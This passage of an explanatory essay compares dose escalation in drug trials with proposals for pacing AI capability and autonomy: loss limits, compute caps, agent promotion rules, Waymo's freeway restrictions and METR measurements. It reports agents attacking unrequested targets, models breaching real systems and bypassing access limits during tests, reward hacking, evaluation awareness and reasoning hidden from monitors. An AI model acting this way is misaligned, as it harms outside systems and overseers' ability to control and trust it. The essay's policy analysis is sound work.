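Earlier trials had been too short to reveal the danger while patients were taking the drug. In one group of 67 patients, nobody showed liver damage during the two to four weeks of treatment, but three died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis within six months. Doctors could easily blame hepatitis B instead of the drug, because the disease also damages the liver.

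Treating a few patients well ahead of the rest would probably have exposed the problem. If fialuridine harmed 7 in 15 people, there was an 85% chance that at least one of three early patients would be harmed. But the researchers would have had to wait at least three months before treating anyone else, since a gap of a day or a week would have made no difference.

### What the European guideline changed

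CORDIS reported that after the TGN1412 trial, a British expert group recommended giving the first dose of a potentially high-risk drug to one person and waiting before treating anyone else. The European regulator issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, asking for more caution over the starting dose, the dose increases and the intervals between volunteers. The Rennes trial prompted the regulator to revise the guideline in 2017, with more attention to repeated doses and to trials that combine several stages.

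Under the revised guideline, companies setting a maximum dose should consider the dose at which the drug fully blocks its target. They may not search for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers. Under this guidance, the company in Rennes would have needed a good reason to go much above 5 mg. When a drug blocks an enzyme, the guideline also recommends longer monitoring, until the enzyme has recovered sufficiently.

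Other parts of the guideline would have helped less. Under the guideline, repeated doses shouldn't normally produce higher blood levels than those already tested with single doses, but by that standard 50 mg a day would probably have looked safe after a single dose of 100 mg. Starting one volunteer a day early wouldn't have protected the others either, because they would have taken four doses by the time he fell ill.

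Under the guideline, companies should justify how long they follow volunteers and consider delayed harms at each review. The guideline's example is an event seven days after a dose. Companies could follow volunteers for much longer, but they would need some reason to suspect a harm like fialuridine's, which took about three months to appear.

### How common serious harm is

Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare. In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues analysed 394 of Pfizer's early non-cancer trials, in which 11,028 participants received a study drug. They found 34 serious adverse events (0.31%), about half related to the drug or a trial procedure. None was life-threatening, and nobody died. With no deaths among that many participants, the true risk of death in such trials is probably below about 1 in 3,700. But these were one company's trials, and many tested drugs that people had taken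 before.

Cancer trials are more dangerous, but their patients are already seriously ill and have some chance of benefiting. Elizabeth Horstmann and colleagues reviewed 460 early cancer trials from 1991 to 2002 and found that about 1 in 200 participants died from toxic effects of the treatment.

An average risk may be a poor guide to the risk of a new kind of drug. After the TGN1412 trial, commentators reassured the public that serious harm was rare, but the Royal Statistical Society points out that their evidence came mainly from conventional chemical drugs. The British regulator had approved only about 40 first-in-human trials of antibodies like TGN1412 in the previous two years, and few drugs of any kind stimulated the immune system so directly.

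## Raising AI capability in steps

Researchers in a first-in-human trial directly set the size of each dose increase in milligrams. AI developers control capability only indirectly, by choosing the data, the training method and the amount of computing power, and they find out afterwards what the model can do. To raise capability in steps, they need a way to measure the size of a step, a limit on that size and a rule for when to take the next one.

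The proposals concern large language models, which developers train in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. Both stages make the model more capable, and much of the debate over raising capability in steps is about which stage to limit.

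### Testing after each multiple of computing power

The first rules measured steps in effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by how much more each calculation achieves than it did with an older method. Doubling both raises effective compute fourfold. Three companies planned to test again for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. The last column shows how many tests the multiple alone would require as effective compute grew a hundredfold.

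| Framework | Multiple | Other trigger | Tests in a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 | Every 3 months | 3 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 | Every 3 months of progress in fine-tuning | 2 |

Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in effective compute between tests to fit a safety buffer. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level. Doctors follow the same principle when they keep each dose increase smaller than the gap between the helpful and harmful doses. But doctors know the rough size of that gap from earlier patients, while Anthropic had no dangerous models from which to measure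 its buffer.

The fixed multiples didn't last. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its multiple with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly. Two months later OpenAI switched to testing each frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) it planned to release, along with internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite centred on risk reports published every three to six months.

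Raw computing power has become a poor guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press article on figures released by Anthropic, reports that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York use that threshold in their laws to define frontier models. Effective compute accounts for better methods in principle, but someone has to estimate how much better they are.

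### From testing to pacing

The early rules allowed a developer to move as fast as it liked between tests, as long as the tests found nothing alarming. In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for a limit on speed as well, which they call pacing. In July, more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

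In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building new AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved no better could take over much of the internet. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

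### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Developers split the text into N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the same number. OpenAI measured it on code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had 0.732. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the newer model about 48%.

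Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method of having one model read another's written reasoning.

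Loss is useful for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also keeps falling after models score close to full marks on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them.

Any agreement would have to come quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer starting from 0.732 would take about 17 months to reach 0.70 at the old rate. At the new rate, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

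The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, but a limit based on a small sample would still be unreliable.

The companies can't directly compare their losses per token either. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this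 difference, but the two companies also test on different text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

It is harder to judge whether developers have reached the milestone. Doctors in STRONG-HF knew before treatment began which potassium reading would stop the next increase. Pachocki gives an example of a milestone but no test for it, and Larsen and colleagues note that the proposal doesn't specify who would decide.

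### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

To show this, Kaplan compared loss with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research group, developed the original version. It assumes that a model's expected result on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

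expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness (a). Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

These are the figures from Anthropic's internal version of the index, as 机器之心 reports them. The losses are comparable only within each company.

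| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

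Loss tracked capability better in 2026. 机器之心 gives losses and capability scores for seven of Anthropic's models from that year, with losses ranging from 0.250 down to 0.225 and scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that two neighbours swap places. So loss can be a good guide to capability while developers are improving pretraining and reinforcement learning together. It fails when they improve only reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining would encourage.

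Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Nobody had capped the loss of these models, and a developer who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

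### Making the number look worse

A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to report a higher loss. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones: changes to the last part of pretraining, different training objectives, and test text in an unfamiliar format.

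Developers may make some of these changes for honest reasons. A developer might switch to predicting several tokens at once because it works better, and the ordinary loss would then be a less informative measure of the model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. But they accept that it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

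Kaplan argues that the capability index is harder to game than loss because customers pay for capability, not low loss. To get a lower index score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. The argument is less persuasive for internal models, which have no customers, though a company's own researchers still want them to work well.

The faulty warfarin meters in ROCKET AF could lead a doctor to raise a dose that was already right. A falsely high loss is dangerous for the same reason, because a developer would seem to have room for another step after already passing the limit.

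### Whether a cap makes training riskier

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. Developers would compensate by giving smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. More reinforcement learning would strengthen such habits.

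As evidence, Kaplan released misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, from automated tests of four models that went through the later stages of training together.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, meaning it most often recognised that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. The comparison also doesn't directly test Kaplan's claim, because the four models differ in the strength of their pretraining. To find out what heavier reinforcement learning does, researchers would have to vary the amount of reinforcement learning instead.

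Pachocki worries instead that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this, and that one of Anthropic's recent models is better than earlier ones at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. The counterargument is that the models used as monitors also improve. Neither company has published a comparison of the two dangers, so the claim that capping pretraining is riskier rests mostly on Anthropic's experience with its own models.

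### Kaplan's alternative

On 30 November Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but hadn't named a concrete measure. Four days later Kaplan named several. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists them: a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers would keep loss as an early warning. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for models the public can't use.

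The index covers much more of what could go wrong, but it can only be measured later than loss, after the model has been through the reinforcement learning that Kaplan considers risky. It therefore makes sense to combine the two, much as a doctor raising a patient's clozapine dose watches CRP for an early warning and troponin for a more specific one. A combination would be harder to agree on, though, because each measure needs its own limit.

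### Waiting before the next step

Developers can also slow down by waiting between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require a longer one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human oversight.

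*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. In November 2026, a nine-month rule would have let each company use only models that had finished training by February for help with research.

On Anthropic's own index, its best internal model rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, a 14-day wait would leave the AI helping with research about a point and a half behind the best available, and a nine-month wait would leave it more than 30 points behind.

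A short wait mainly catches problems that show up quickly. Two weeks would have been long enough to reveal the harm from TGN1412 or BIA 10-2474, but the harm from fialuridine took about three months to appear. The comparison with drugs may be too pessimistic, because testers can examine a model far more intensively in two weeks than doctors can examine a patient. But the wait won't reveal a fault that appears only once the model is doing real research.

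Anthropic announced in late November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into research on security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). By Kaplan's own argument, the delay limits only part of the company's progress, because reinforcement learning on existing models can continue.

A government could impose a limit more directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its 2026 rate over those 18 months, it would drop by about 0.23, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in late 2026. The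 loss may well fall less than that, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows how close today's models are to the lowest possible loss.

### Capping the computing power for research

Instead of measuring models, an agreement could limit what goes into making them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a plan for the AI Futures Project:

1. Each company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
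2. It classifies each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable. Experiments, data generation and training new models all count.
3. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.
4. It keeps the share used for capabilities research below a cap, and moves the rest to serving customers and to safety work.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to prepare something more lasting.

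In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, so a 15% cap cuts that by about three-quarters. But because the cap applies to a share, the company would be doing as much capabilities research as before once its total computing power had grown a little over fourfold. A cap that stayed at 15% would therefore slow progress less each year, unless the company stopped buying chips.

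An earlier, stricter proposal by Lifland and colleagues would have required companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they published, leaving 5% for everything else. With publication required, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, since a company has little reason to make a discovery that it must give to its competitors. Larsen and Dean's auditors would have to decide, and the two admit that safety research is hard to define precisely.

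Under all these limits, developers could stop training stronger models but keep finding better methods. The first model after a limit ends could then be a very large step, which would defeat the purpose of small steps. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, six months of unused improvements in pretraining would lower the loss by about 0.08 at once. Thieves could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly.

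Larsen and colleagues consider stored-up progress the main weakness of a limit on loss, but still favour one. The limit would backfire only if the later rush did more harm than the delay did good, and governments could soften that rush by relaxing the limit gradually. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, which would leave less progress to store up but would be harder to police than a limit on finished models.

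### Rivals who don't slow down

A company that slows down alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei proposes starting with a step one company can take by itself, letting in outside evaluators, then seeking agreement among companies in democratic countries and finally with China. Some of the most helpful agreements are legally difficult for competitors to make without government support.

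Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models' answers and could steal American methods. The argument's strength depends on how much Chinese progress comes from those sources. If the American companies are eight months ahead and slow down by a year, they keep a lead only if the slowdown also delays Chinese companies by more than four months. Lifland and colleagues give no firm estimate of that delay. They want international limits to replace domestic ones as early as possible.

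Supporters of pacing also disagree about what the word means. Lifland and colleagues use it to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built, and the first of their four options is a temporary halt to all improvement. Amodei uses it to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. A company could therefore keep a promise to pace itself while hardly slowing down.

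One reply is to write the promise as a number that an outsider can check, such as a number of days or a share of computing power. Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit the risk itself, for example by capping the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that cap would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Assessors would also have to estimate a risk that no one has measured, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an incompetent or ill-intentioned government could more easily misuse such a subjective limit.

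## Raising AI autonomy in steps

Developers can limit what their models may do even as the models become more capable. Capability is what a system can do, and it comes mainly from training. The autonomy level is how much the system may do without a person's approval, and people set it through rules and software settings. For example, a model that can write and send emails might be allowed only to draft them.

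Autonomy is easier to raise and lower than capability. Training a model takes a long time and changes many abilities at once, and developers can't neatly remove one ability afterwards. But they can change a permission in minutes, and set it separately for each task, user or place. For driverless cars, the permission can apply to a specific area. A map from California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, shows where Waymo may operate in the north of the state, including an area approved in November 2025.

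A limit on what an AI may do works only if something enforces it. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, distinguishes nominal from effective autonomy. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) Nominal autonomy covers what the agent's official workflow allows. Effective autonomy covers everything the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed. If an agent's job is to read a database but its password also lets it delete records, a written rule against deleting doesn't reduce its effective autonomy, so someone has to replace the password with a read-only one.

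### A promotion rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for deciding when an agent may do more. The agent has a separate level for each skill:

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Learn from examples | Guides what it learns |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that stay isolated | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves each item before it takes effect |
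| Autonomous | Do the task by itself | Steps in for exceptions |

A person decides when the agent may leave the first level. After that, promotion depends on the agent's recent work, divided into windows with the same number of outputs:

correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / outputs in the window

The agent moves up a level only if it meets all these conditions:

1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
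2. The rate is also below a fixed limit.
3. If a validated quality score is available, a set share of the outputs in the window reach a minimum score.
4. A person approves the promotion, and the system records the approval.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 12, 9, 7 and then 4 outputs in successive windows of 50. The correction rate has fallen from 24% to 8%, so if the limit is 10%, the agent passes the first two conditions. If the required share is 90% and 46 of the last 50 outputs reach the minimum score, it also passes the third. A person can then approve the promotion.

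The system lowers the agent's level automatically, without approval, if the correction rate rises above another limit or the work becomes too unlike what the agent has handled before. Using a rate instead of a single error keeps random variation from causing constant level changes, much as the extra 0.3 on either side of the INR range does for warfarin doses. To regain its level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again, including approval.

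An agent can meet the first condition without improving. If its true correction rate stays at 6%, the rate in one window of 50 will be lower than in another about four times in ten by chance, so the agent will pass sooner or later. An agent with no corrections three windows ago can't pass, because its rate can't go below zero.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

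Weber and Taneja's evidence comes from a small pilot, which they say only illustrates how the system works. They used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a second AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average rose from 0.717 with simple retrieval from an expert's material to 0.957 after the system had turned that material into guidance on method and style. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and switching to a method that combines different answers restored it to 0.957. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The pilot measured only answer quality, so it can't show whether agents promoted under the rule are safe to leave alone.

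### Levels for clinical AI

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of autonomy for AI in medicine. At the first, the AI compares the output of a conventional rule-based system with the patient's records and flags anything that doesn't fit. At the second, it can offer recommendations and help prepare messages, which people review. At the third, it can act directly in a few clearly defined situations, still under supervision. Zabolotnii and colleagues don't treat full autonomy as the goal.

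They also point out that a system with acceptable average quality can be dangerous if its worst errors occur in high-risk cases. Weber and Taneja's correction rate counts a clumsy sentence and a missed allergy as one correction each. A hospital using their rule would need a separate, much lower limit for dangerous errors.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four similar stages for business agents, and an agent can be moved back a stage. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, illustrates the scheme but does not test it. Support for such schemes still comes mostly from argument.

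### What a clean record shows

Dangerous errors should be rare, so an agent may have none on its record when someone decides whether to promote it. If it fails with probability p on each action, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Actions without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
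|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 actions without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent taking 300 actions a day would fail about three times a day. The same formula gave the 39% upper limit on the rate of harm in a drug trial where six volunteers were unharmed.

The limit applies only to the kinds of task in the record. If 290 of the 300 actions were file edits and 10 were deletions, the failure rate for deletions could still be as high as 26%. If the agent has never made a payment, its record sets no limit on how often payments would go wrong. This is a good reason to grant autonomy one skill at a time, as Weber and Taneja propose.

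The formula also assumes failures are independent. Copies of the same software tend to fail in the same situations, so 300 easy, similar actions may provide little more evidence than a handful would.

### How much autonomy people give agents

The best data on how much autonomy people allow AI come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In early 2026 it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch this off. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But some of the difference in approval may also be because people who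 trusted the agent from the start were more likely to keep using it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that agents' longest runs without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so greater capability probably wasn't the only cause. Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, partly because one model was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Few people would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time, even though that capability is impressive.

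Frequent approval requests can make people careless, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

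Results like these would make a promotion rule based on corrections unreliable. If an agent kept making the same errors while its reviewer's catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, its correction rate would fall by about 70% and the agent would seem to have improved. The results also make a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. If reviewers catch 13.6% of failures, 300 actions with no failure noticed are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

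Anthropic's solution was auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users therefore got a more autonomous agent without it first having to prove reliable on their own work. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Human reviewers did worse than the classifier in the experiment, though someone who has just seen three blocked actions may look more carefully.

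### Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025 (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). A year later, it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In between, the company restricted freeway driving several times. The table's first three rows come from the account Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last row comes from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

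| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo's safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco | The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again |
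| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software in all its driverless cars | Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June |
| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a closed section of freeway, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide |

The May response shows how quickly a company can withdraw permission. Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after the incidents, whereas the software fix took about a month to begin. In November, too, the cars lost only one permission, so Waymo could keep its taxis running on city streets and continue testing on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

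Restoring the permission was harder to get right. *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo gradually brought passengers back to freeways from late July, starting in Phoenix. The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them, but in November cars entered one again. Regulators are investigating a similar problem with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the illegal passes of school buses happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. A software update is like a new filler in a phenytoin capsule in that experience with the old version may no longer apply.

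Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That average can be accurate and still be a poor measure of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, which make up a tiny part of all driving. The seven cars that made the same mistake on one day in May also show why a fleet's trips aren't independent tests.

California acted on a warning sign, as no one had reported a collision or injury in the closed lanes. Its vehicle regulator called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Before lifting the ban, the regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), but in late November it was still working on a remedy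 for the closed-lane problem.

### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its strongest models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In Burugupalli and colleagues' terms, the models had a great deal of effective autonomy despite having little nominal autonomy.

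Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for such cases. All the cases it found came from tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic also added a faster control, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

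In October, Anthropic reported further, less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

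Searching old transcripts finds a failure only after it has happened, perhaps long after. A single web form among millions of transcripts is also easier to miss than a car in a closed freeway lane.

Slow detection is a problem for promotion rules because Weber and Taneja measure their windows in outputs rather than days. An agent that produces 50 outputs a day could complete four windows of 50 in four days and be promoted. If a serious failure takes 60 days to discover, the agent will have produced 3,000 outputs by the time anyone learns of one from its first day. As with drug doses, the time between steps should be at least as long as the harm takes to show. A company that doesn't want to wait two months between promotions therefore needs to find failures sooner.

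## Whether AI meets the conditions that dose feedback needs

Finding an AI failure sooner helps only if the developer can trust the measurement and still undo the damage. Buclin and colleagues' conditions for blood-level monitoring include a consistent link between the level and harm, and effects that reverse when the level falls. Measuring a drug's blood level doesn't change how the drug acts, whereas a model can sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

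### Measuring capability

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR pays experts to attempt software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take experts about two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

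The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for clozapine's whole target range.

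Changing the tasks also changes the result, much as a new thromboplastin changed the prothrombin time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurement for METR, adding longer and more open-ended tasks, and concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But the human times for the new set of tasks are mostly estimates, and few of the tasks test judgement.

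The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A developer could therefore use the time horizon to judge how fast capability is growing, but not to tell how close a particular model is to a dangerous level.

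### From test scores to real work and real harm

Models do worse on work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

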